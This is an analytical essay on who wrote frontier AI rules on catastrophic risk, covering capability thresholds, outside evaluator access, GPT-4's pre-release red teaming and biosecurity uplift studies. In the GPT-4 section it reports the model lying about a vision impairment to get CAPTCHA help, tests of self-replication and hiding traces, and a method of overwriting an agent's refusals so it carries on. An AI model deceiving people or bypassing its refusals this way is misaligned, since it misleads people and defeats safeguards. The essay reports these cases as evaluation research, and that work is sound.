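# Did AI developers write the rules on catastrophic risk because only they had the models and the experts?

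## The explanation and how it can be tested

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their models write text and software and answer questions across most of science, and some of these abilities could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Starting in 2023, the developers published rules on when a model is too dangerous to release without further protection. These were the first such rules, and the companies wrote them for their own models.

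A common explanation is that AI developers wrote the rules on catastrophic risk because only they had the models, the people to test them and the knowledge of how attacks work. If this expertise explanation is right, rule-writing should pass to governments and independent bodies as they acquire models and staff. Developers continuing to write the rules after outsiders had acquired both would be evidence against it.

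### Thresholds and safeguards

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Testers often measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than with other tools such as a search engine. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards.

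Suppose a framework sets its threshold at a model that could give real help in making a biological weapon to a novice, someone with no laboratory training. The developer tests each new model before release and, if the model gives that help, must add safeguards, such as a filter that blocks answers on the subject. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that something close to this happened in 2025, when several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The companies therefore also had to decide how much doubt they would accept. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year, and most such measures remained voluntary.

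### The argument and its early supporters

Set out in steps, the expertise explanation runs as follows:

1. Only the developers had the unreleased models.
2. Only the developers had staff able to test them.
3. Only the developers had the threat knowledge, meaning knowledge of how attackers carry out an attack and which steps they find hard. Without it a tester cannot judge whether a model's help matters.
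4. Writing rules on catastrophic risk requires all three.

These premises support only the conclusion that nobody but the developers could have written the rules. A company with the models, the staff and the knowledge could still have published nothing, so a full account also needs a motive to explain why the developers wrote them.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, gave an early public version of the argument on the American television programme *Meet the Press* in May 2023. Futurism's *What could possibly go wrong?* quotes him as saying, "There's no one in the government who could get it right." He wanted the existing companies to define reasonable boundaries instead. A month earlier, Fortune (2023) had quoted him as saying that very few people in government understood the technology and that industry should first try to put its own house in order. Both remarks concern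 people's understanding of the technology. Schmidt did not mention access to unreleased models, a separate obstacle that a company can remove by granting permission.

In the same television interview, Schmidt also worried that governments always write early regulation in a restrictive way, and he preferred an agreement among the main companies to avoid a race to the bottom (Hetzner, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*). That is an argument for keeping government out even if it had the experts. He did not speak for the whole industry. Semafor contrasted his tone that month with Sam Altman's at OpenAI and Sundar Pichai's at Google, and reported Pichai's view that governments should develop policy frameworks for AI.

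The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, accepted part of the argument but drew a different conclusion. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that only the organisations developing AI were testing its safety. Because they were also competing to build the best models, he did not want them "marking their own homework", and he announced a government institute to do the testing. He added that only governments can properly assess risks to national security, which is hard to reconcile with the third premise. However, his view on legislation was close to Schmidt's, and he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood.

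Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute objected on the day of the speech. In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), he called this picture of ignorance too bleak, because researchers had already done a lot to explain how AI works and to map its risks. His objection challenges the fourth premise, since it suggests that lawmakers may not need everything the developers know. It is weaker for catastrophic risk, though, because the research he had in mind dealt with social and ethical risks.

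Three years later, people were still making versions of the argument. In Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (summer 2026), Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, an American think tank, blamed the government's difficulties with AI partly on its failure to recruit and keep technical staff. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, pointed to access instead. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that outsiders find it difficult to judge how fast the technology is moving because most research happens inside the frontier companies.

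### Which parts of rule-writing need an unreleased model?

Rule-writing is better divided into four jobs with different requirements: measuring a capability, choosing the threshold, choosing the safeguard and enforcing the rule. The fourth premise treats them as a single task.

The first two premises are most plausible for measuring a model's capabilities before release, which requires access to the unreleased model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems with testing only the public product. Its guardrails can hide what the model is able to do, query limits may leave too few results for sound statistics, and any danger is discovered only after the public has the model. Outsiders can design a test using older models, but they need access to a new model to learn its results.

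Choosing a threshold is different, because an official can set one based on training compute without having seen a model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe compute thresholds as one of two alternatives to capability thresholds. A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a US executive order, since rescinded, set a reporting duty at 10<sup>26</sup>, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. However, Koessler and colleagues consider training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, useful mainly as a first filter.

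A risk threshold directly limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Koessler and colleagues apply the same idea to AI. In their example, a company releases a system and accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor will acquire a biological weapon. Estimating whether the increase is 0.01% or 1% takes access to the system, testers and knowledge of the threats. Deciding whether 0.01% is tolerable is a value judgment that involves weighing harms against benefits, choosing how much the cost of precautions should count and settling how to handle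 uncertainty. For that reason, Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as ultimately the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds.

A defender of the expertise explanation can fairly reply that setting thresholds takes threat knowledge. Developers mostly use capability thresholds, and to get from a tolerable level of harm to a capability, somebody must build a risk model that maps how the capability could lead to harm. Koessler and colleagues also think that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions, and recommend that companies rely primarily on capability thresholds for now. The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it rests on the third premise, not the first. A pathogen specialist doesn't need to have used an unreleased model to say which steps in making a weapon defeat most novices.

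Choosing the safeguard falls somewhere in between. A lawmaker can require that a model above the threshold has a working filter, or can state the result the filter must achieve and leave the method to the company. To check whether a particular filter is good enough, somebody has to attack it with the model running behind it. Charnock and colleagues note that technical details, such as filter settings and measured error rates, help outside testers find gaps but would also help attackers if the details leaked.

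Enforcement first requires legal authority. An enforcer must be able to check a company's measurements, but it can order the company to open its records or send in its own tester. A developer may follow its own rule faithfully, but it can also rewrite the rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar "trust but verify" division of labour, in which policymakers set clear standards, industry contributes its expertise and independent parties verify the safety claims.

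A monopoly on unreleased models would therefore explain why developers did the measuring. It does not explain why they also chose the thresholds.

### Levels of access

What outsiders can find out about a model depends partly on their level of access. The lowest level is the public product, with all its refusals and filters in place.

Pre-release access is permission to test a model before the public can use it. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while under the European Union's code of practice at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In a short period, testers can run the tests they already have, but they usually lack the time to design new ones or repeat those that failed.

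A safeguards-off model is a version of a model with refusals and filters removed. Testers need it to determine whether a model that doesn't answer is refusing or lacks the ability.

A higher level of access adds the model's reasoning text and its training checkpoints. The reasoning text, or chain of thought, is what a model writes out before answering, and testers can use it to tell whether a poor score reflects a real limit or a refusal. Checkpoints are versions of the model saved during training. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, received raw reasoning text from the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a pilot exercise in early 2026. Charnock and colleagues still class this level as black-box access because testers only send inputs and read what comes back. Grey-box access adds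 a partial view of the model's internal workings and the ability to train it further, and white-box access opens those workings fully. Both allow more accurate tests but also make it easier for a tester to reconstruct trade secrets.

The highest level in use is employee-level access, which is close to that of the developer's own risk staff and covers internal tools, documents and colleagues. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun to give a METR team this kind of access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company itself understands. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally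 privileged information or the architecture of the models. The arrangement is therefore broader than white-box access in some respects and narrower in others. Anthropic's list of what evaluators need, which Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives in full, also treats expertise and sufficient access as separate items, alongside independence and freedom to publish.

Even an evaluator that is free to publish its conclusions may have to leave out evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a separate study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had access to sensitive internal data, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published text. According to the assessment, Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could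 accelerate other developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but a legislator who wants to base a rule on the evidence would see little of it.

### Rival explanations and their predictions

At least three other explanations fit the same history. The developers may have filled a gap because no public agency had the task of writing such rules. They may have hoped to shape the coming law or prevent it. Or the companies' founders may already have worried about catastrophe from AI and would have written rules even if others had been able to.

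Each explanation has some initial support. Axios noted in 2026 that Congress had still not passed comprehensive AI safety legislation after years of bipartisan effort. Schmidt's dislike of restrictive regulation is consistent with a hope of forestalling new laws, and Sunak observed that many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of the dangers. The explanations can be true together, so it is useful to ask where their predictions differ.

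| Explanation | Prediction once outsiders gain access | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Only developers had the expertise | Outsiders start to choose thresholds and safeguards as their access and staff grow | Outsiders write rules without the models, or have the models and staff and still write none |
| No agency had the task | Little changes until a legislature assigns the task; rules then follow even where access is poor | An agency has a clear mandate and leaves the rules to developers because it cannot test models |
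| Developers hoped to shape or forestall law | Developers allow testing but try to keep control of thresholds and publication; their own rules follow the threat of legislation | Developers support binding rules stricter than their own when no law is in prospect |
| Founders already held these worries | Access makes little difference; worried founders write rules early, and rivals with similar models write them late or not at all | Companies write similar rules at similar times whatever their founders believed |

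A reasonable starting date for the test is November 2023, when governments and AI companies agreed at a summit in Britain to work together on testing new models before release, as City AM's *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak* reported. Legislation is slow, so a lack of outside rules in the following year would prove little. By late 2026, slow legislation is a weaker explanation for the delay, although ETV Bharat still reported that details about the technology and its risks had come primarily from the companies.

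The expertise explanation also risks becoming impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that outsiders needed one more level of access. Judging each job by what it requires avoids this problem. Weak access can excuse a government for not measuring a new model's capabilities, but it is a poor excuse for not deciding how much risk the public should bear.

Other industries provide a further check. Aircraft manufacturers, banks and drug companies have all known more about their products than their regulators have. If knowing more were enough to decide who writes the rules, these companies would have written the rules for their industries too.

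## GPT-4 before its release, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In the months before, it let outsiders test the model for dangers, including whether it could help people with weapons of mass destruction. This is the first well-documented case of pre-release testing for catastrophic risk. At the time, no developer had published a safety framework and no government had an AI testing institute, so the explanation that developers wrote the rules because only they had the models and the experts should be strongest here.

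### The outside experts

Most of what the public knows about GPT-4's testing before release comes from the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's own account of the model's risks, published in March 2023. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts the same month. It engaged more than 50 for red teaming, which means trying to draw harmful output or behaviour from a system to find its weaknesses. Some worked on chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk or cybersecurity. Others came from fields such as fairness, disinformation, law, education, economics and healthcare, so only part of the effort concerned mass harm.

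Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, reported for the Financial Times that each expert spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and that most of those she interviewed earned about $100 an hour. If 50 people worked on those terms, OpenAI bought 500 to 2,000 hours of testing for $50,000 to $200,000, which any national government could have afforded.

The experts used an early version of the model, GPT-4-early, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but given few safeguards. They also tried later versions whose safeguards were still under development.

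To assess the risk from nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. In some cases GPT-4 shortened the research by several hours without loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the information would be most useful to people without formal scientific training. However, the answers were often too vague to use or contained errors, especially when they were long. OpenAI did not report how many testers or questions this early, rough measurement of uplift involved, and the testers did not estimate how likely anyone was to use the model to develop such weapons. The cybersecurity specialists found that GPT-4 could explain some weaknesses in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them.

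Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, told Murgia that he had used GPT-4 to suggest a new compound that could act as a chemical weapon. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report that testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. The two statements may concern different tests, since White had connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. Outside readers can't settle the matter, because OpenAI decided what to publish.

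OpenAI also chose which experts to consult. It acknowledged that they mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that the way it found them probably favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. Many of the testers Murgia interviewed considered the assessment rigorous. Aviv Ovadya of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, another member of the red team, argued in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* that such testing needed to go further.

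### What the Alignment Research Center could test

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, studied whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers, obtain money and computing power, and keep itself running without human help. This danger did not depend on a human attacker. ARC's evaluation team, led by Beth Barnes, later became METR.

OpenAI gave ARC early access to several versions of GPT-4, but not to the version it eventually released. ARC also could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on examples of the task. Fine-tuning matters because a model may fail at a task due to tendencies that a little training would remove. It may also produce an answer that it cannot do something when it can.

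ARC connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code, write out its reasoning and delegate work to copies of itself. The team then set it tasks such as phishing a particular person, installing another language model on a new server and hiding its traces on the current server. Barnes explained in *Crash Testing GPT-4* in June 2023 that a person acted as the model's web browser and carried out its commands, because the team had no good way to connect it to the internet. People also corrected by hand some mistakes that fine-tuning might fix, to see whether the model would then succeed.

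In the best-known test, GPT-4 sought help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs, by messaging a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The exchange is evidence that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie, but much weaker evidence that it could act independently, because a person was operating the browser.

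ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating themselves. OpenAI wrote that the model was "probably not yet capable" of doing so. It added that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the released model.

The missing version of GPT-4 turned out to matter. Later in 2023, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, tested four agents, which are models connected to software that lets them act, on 12 tasks. Two of the agents differed only in their version of GPT-4. According to *ARC Evals new report*, the agent with the released version completed three more tasks than the one with the early version. The size of the gap is uncertain because the whole study had only 48 runs, one for each agent on each task. Exam results would not have revealed the gap. In OpenAI's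 *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exams before its final stage of training and 74.0% after it.

All four agents completed only the easiest tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues judged them far from able to replicate on their own. They did not think their tests could rule out this ability in the next generation of models. They also found a partial substitute for testing a model without safeguards. When an agent refused a task, a person replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task", and the agent usually carried on. An outsider could do this with a model already on sale, although this method would not reveal everything that fine-tuning might.

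ARC had little say over the release. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR later described the work on GPT-4 as an informal pilot and asked people not to call it an audit. The team had worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave it no right to disclose its findings outside the company, and there was no formal expectation that they would affect the decision to release. Three days after the release, in METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), Barnes had already called the testing so far "insufficient for many reasons". The arrangement was very different from the employee-level access that METR received at Anthropic in 2026.

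The evaluators, like the developer, chose to keep some information secret. *Managing risks of our own work* explains that they removed complete transcripts and detailed accounts of their agents' strengths from the later study because they worried about helping others build more capable agents. They had some reason to worry, since the creator of Auto-GPT, an early agent program, said that a description of ARC's tests in the system card had inspired him.

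### What governments had

OpenAI's account of the testing mentions no government tester. Murgia listed 14 members of the red team with their employers, which were mainly universities, research institutes and companies and included no government body. This suggests that no government tested the model, but officials could have done so in confidence. Neither account records a government asking for access and being refused.

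Official attention is easier to find after the release. Information Age's *Capability testing of GPT-4 revealed, as EU regulatory pressure persists* reports that a technology ethics group complained about GPT-4 to the US Federal Trade Commission, and that European authorities were scrutinising OpenAI by the time the red team's findings reached the press. In the summer of 2023, several months after GPT-4 became publicly available, about 2,200 people took part in a public red-teaming challenge at DEF CON, a hacker conference in the United States. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic participated, and the event had the White House's blessing, according to Computing's *The social engineering of the self*.

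Governments very probably had people who could have tested the model earlier on the weapons questions. States have employed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons specialists for decades, and OpenAI's testers needed subject knowledge, an account and at most a working week. Heather Frase, who tested GPT-4's ability to assist crimes, had expertise in operational tests of major defence systems, although she worked at a Georgetown University research centre. ARC's tests were more demanding because they required engineers who could build software around the model, and it is less clear whether any government had a team ready to do that in 2022.

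Governments also learned from the developers. The 2023 US executive order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines for red teaming. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), those guidelines were to draw partly on methods that companies such as OpenAI had developed. This supports the second premise of the expertise explanation, since the developers had more practice at testing.

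The claim that only developers had the models and the experts does not explain why governments were absent in 2022. Governments had weapons specialists and could have paid for their time, but no public body had the task of testing unreleased models, and OpenAI was free to choose its testers. The rival explanation, that developers wrote the rules because no public body was doing so, fits these facts at least as well.

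### The MIT exercise with public chatbots

Some outsiders investigated the same dangers without special access. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four people without a scientific background had one hour to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. They used GPT-4, with a limit of 25 questions, along with GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open-source models.

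Within the hour, the chatbots had named four viruses as possible pandemic threats and given general guidance on how someone might try to obtain them. The chatbots seldom refused, and the groups easily got round most of the refusals. Soice and colleagues concluded that existing safety training was inadequate, but recognised that the chatbots could not yet reliably lead a novice through the whole process. Specialists noticed that one answer left out an important practical obstacle, which the students had no reason to suspect.

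The exercise was good evidence that the safeguards on products already in public use were weak, but poor evidence of uplift. No group worked with search engines alone, so nobody could tell how much of the information the participants would have found anyway. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), published the same month, treated it as an open question whether chatbots were better than search engines at teaching such subjects. The participants had also heard experts discuss biological risks beforehand, and the instructors kept no detailed records of the prompts. Soice and colleagues themselves called the work a qualitative exercise, not a rigorous experiment.

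Better access would have solved only some of these problems. The groups could have used a model without safeguards to distinguish refusals from gaps in knowledge, and access before release would have let them give a warning before the public was exposed. But they could have added a control group without OpenAI's permission if they had had more people and time. OpenAI's own comparison with search engines used unreleased versions of GPT-4, but it was also difficult to check because the company didn't publish sample sizes.

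### Access and judgement

The first premise of the expertise explanation, that only developers had the models, holds for GPT-4. Before the release, only OpenAI could give testers access to the model, and it set the conditions for that access.

The third premise, that only developers had knowledge of the threats, does not hold. OpenAI wrote that it had engaged the experts partly to test areas "that require expertise to evaluate". Universities, research institutes and specialist firms had knowledge of chemical weapons, pathogens and cyberattacks, and developers later bought more of it from consultancies such as Gryphon Scientific. ARC is a more mixed example, because Barnes had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI before she led its evaluations. She was no longer at either company by 2022, but she may have acquired some of her skills there.

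Each expert saw a few hours of results in one field, while OpenAI received all the results and could compare successive versions of the model. A defender of the explanation could point to this real advantage, but it came from how OpenAI had arranged the work. The company could have given the full results to a government or an independent panel.

OpenAI also drew on outside judgement in deciding to release GPT-4. It asked forecasters with strong track records how different launch plans would affect the risk of a race between AI companies, in which safety standards might fall. They predicted that delaying the launch by another six months would reduce that risk. OpenAI, which had already spent six months on safety work, released the model in March 2023. The forecast did not prove this decision wrong, since a delay also has drawbacks. But OpenAI could have shared everything about the model that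 outsiders needed to weigh those drawbacks against the risk.

OpenAI published no capability threshold for GPT-4, but within three months of the release, outsiders were proposing thresholds of their own. Soice and colleagues wanted independent specialists in catastrophic biological risk to evaluate every new language model larger than GPT-3 before the public could use it. Barnes, at ARC, was drafting standards under which a developer should train a model beyond GPT-4's abilities only after careful evaluation. If a model could plausibly replicate itself when no human resisted, the developer would need some other argument that it was safe. Soice's group had used only public chatbots, and Barnes's team had never been able to fine-tune GPT-4. Neither group had the authority to make a developer comply, so ARC's ideas could take effect only if the companies chose to adopt them.

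## Biology and cyber specialists hired by the developers

OpenAI recruited individual experts to test GPT-4. From 2023, developers also hired specialist firms to write test questions, run experiments and mark the answers. These firms supplied much of the knowledge about threats in the early evaluations. A government could have hired them too. This counts against the claim that developers wrote the rules because only they had the experts, unless the developers contributed something that outsiders could not have found elsewhere.

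### Gryphon Scientific

Gryphon Scientific was a biosafety and biosecurity consultancy in Maryland. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023), prepared for a United States Senate forum in December 2023, described the firm's work on AI. Anthropic had originally approached the firm for red teaming, and since February 2023 Gryphon had worked with several developers. Its staff on these projects had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity.

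Gryphon wrote a rubric of several dozen questions covering every stage of making and using a biological weapon, focusing on gaps in knowledge that could hold an attacker back. The team asked each question at least ten times, because a language model may answer the same question differently. The models often made mistakes or invented facts, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and some of the critical ones nearly always. An occasional correct answer is more useful to a trained scientist, who may recognise it among the wrong ones, than to a novice who can't.

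Gryphon also examined how quickly the models were improving. With the developers' help, it tested versions that simulated the performance of models from several months or a year earlier, asking more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. The earlier versions did significantly worse. Extrapolating from this short trend, Casagrande thought that a study one year earlier would probably have found little risk, and that a study one year later might find models that could truly help with misuse. No outsider could have made the comparison alone, because only the developers could supply the older versions.

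Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (July 2023) reports more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts over six months. Anthropic does not name the experts, but the dates and the description fit Gryphon. They first helped define what would count as dangerous: which information mattered, how an attacker would have to combine it, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would need to be. They then learned to get round the model's refusals, using an interface without the public product's monitoring. Anthropic concluded that the model's contribution to misuse was probably small but growing fairly fast, and that serious risks could arise within two to three years. It kept the detailed findings secret.

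The firm also had some influence on the safeguards. It held workshops where more than 20 biosecurity experts discussed the most dangerous kinds of misuse and the gaps in knowledge that currently prevent them. Their list of misuses included damage to ecosystems and attacks on laboratories as well as weapons aimed at people. Anthropic wanted the list so it could train its models not to help with such plans. Casagrande also mentions developing biosecurity policies for language models, so outsiders were apparently helping to write some of the developers' rules by the end of 2023.

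### Earlier work for the US government

The US government had hired the same firm, Gryphon, for a similar job eight years earlier. In October 2014 the government paused federal funding for some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) commissioned Gryphon to assess the risks and benefits independently, according to the federal biosecurity advisory board, NSABB (2016). CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* puts the contract at $1.1 million and the assessment at 1,001 pages. Casagrande (2015), the study's principal investigator, presented the plan to the board in *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research*.

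The NIH commissioned a separate ethical analysis rather than leaving the decision to Gryphon, and the board was responsible for recommending to the government how to judge proposed experiments. Officials therefore already had an example of how to buy knowledge about threats while a public body advised on what risk was acceptable.

Gryphon had many other public clients. Pandora Report's *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection* describes two decades of support for decision-makers in government and business. In April 2024 Deloitte (2024) announced that it had bought substantially all of Gryphon's assets and would take on its team. Washington Technology's *Deloitte acquires public health research firm* (2024) identifies the buyer as Deloitte's government and public services practice. The specialists who had tested models for the developers joined a business that works for federal agencies.

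The two jobs differed in access and authority. The NIH was commissioning a study of research that the government itself funded, while Gryphon in 2023 needed a model without its usual monitoring, which only the developer could provide. A defender of the expertise explanation could point to this difference, but it does not show that the state lacked people who understood biological weapons. Anthropic itself wrote in 2023 that the national security community already had plenty of expertise to draw on. For nuclear weapons, where much of the knowledge is secret, government specialists later did the red teaming themselves.

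From July 2024, researchers at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory also assessed how well OpenAI's GPT-4o could help people with standard biology laboratory tasks (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024, *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*). Gryphon had started work for Anthropic more than a year earlier.

### Comparing the models with a search engine

Casagrande acknowledged that Gryphon's rubric could not measure uplift, which takes a comparison with a control group that lacks the model.

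Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, compared attack planning with and without language models at RAND, an American research organisation, using models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three people each played attackers in one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while two others also had one of two unnamed language models. The teams had seven weeks, and at most 80 hours per member, to write a plan for a biological attack.

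Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues calculated each plan's viability by multiplying the two scores and taking the square root. This penalises a plan that is weak on one of them. For example, scores of 1 and 9 give a viability of 3, while their ordinary average is 5.

Plans from teams with an AI model scored 3.30 on average, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance, but with so few teams, the study could also have missed a real effect. The judges did not rate any plan satisfactory. One of the models refused many detailed questions, so its users often went back to ordinary searches. The result therefore reflects that model's safeguards as well as its knowledge.

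Of three additional teams, two had little experience of biology or language models, and their plans were the worst and third-worst of all 15. The other team, which was skilled at getting round safeguards, produced the best plan, with a score of 5.24. However, fewer judges had assessed that plan, and Mouton and colleagues attributed its biology score mainly to careful reading of published research. They concluded that differences between teams probably affected the scores more than access to a model did.

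Casagrande, whose firm had collaborated on the exercise, had given the senators a more worrying preliminary result. He reported that teams with a model planned the operational side of an attack significantly better, though not the scientific side. The final report gives this some support. Teams with one of the models matched or beat the internet-only team on operational feasibility in all four scenarios, but teams with the other did so in only two.

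Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, suggested that RAND might have overstated its conclusion that language models did not increase the risk of an attack, because the exercise dealt only with planning.

OpenAI published a larger study in the same month. For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), it recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 alongside the internet. Gryphon wrote the marking scheme and five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. One of its specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. Casagrande was a co-author of the paper.

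Experts with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for making several comparisons, which increases the chance of mistaking a random difference for a real one. OpenAI would have found a significant difference if it had examined only total accuracy, which would not have required the correction. The company itself questioned whether the usual standard for significance suits this purpose, since missing a real danger may be much worse than raising a false alarm.

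The difference between experts and students is also hard to interpret, because only the experts had a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while the students lost time trying to get around refusals. The participants worked alone for at most five hours and only had to write down what they would do.

In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory experiment in which eight people carried out basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The company's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no evidence of uplift, but even the participants without Claude did surprisingly well. With so few people and such easy tasks, the pilot could reveal little about harder work.

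In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They asked 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to attempt five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions each, and their only laboratory training was in safety. The researchers who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

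The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with models managed this (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rate they saw in the group without models, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

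Other results slightly favoured the models. Among participants with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, the core task that most people completed, compared with 55.3% of those without. The difference was just short of statistical significance. The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

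The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into capable laboratory workers within eight weeks. It is weak evidence about trained scientists, novices with more practice at using models, or newer models. It also did not test whether participants could obtain materials and set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

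These experiments were not fully independent of the industry or of each other. Gryphon worked for Anthropic, collaborated with RAND, and designed and marked the tasks for OpenAI. Anthropic co-sponsored the large laboratory trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders could comment on the design but had no authority over it. These ties do not make the results wrong, but a government that wanted an independent opinion would have had to commission its own study.

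### Contractors in the system cards

By 2025 developers were using contractors for several parts of the biological tests in their system cards. When Anthropic tested its Claude 4 models, it gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the groups had eight to ten people, that Anthropic had contracted them from Sepal AI and Mercor, and that Deloitte graded the plans. Deloitte had taken over Gryphon's team the year before, so some of Gryphon's specialists may have graded these plans too, although the institute does not identify the graders.

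Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors than the control group. A few months earlier, Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) had reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped participants somewhat in a similar experiment, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would help novices, so it added safeguards as a precaution. Participants in the laboratory trial could also use Claude Opus 4, so the same generation of models greatly improved written plans but produced little clear improvement in laboratory work.

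The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, listed a human uplift trial for Anthropic but none for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. The list evidently leaves out OpenAI's 2024 study, so it probably covers only the models that were current in mid-2025. Even so, the difference is hard to explain by capability alone, because all seven companies had their own models and several could easily have afforded the same contractors.

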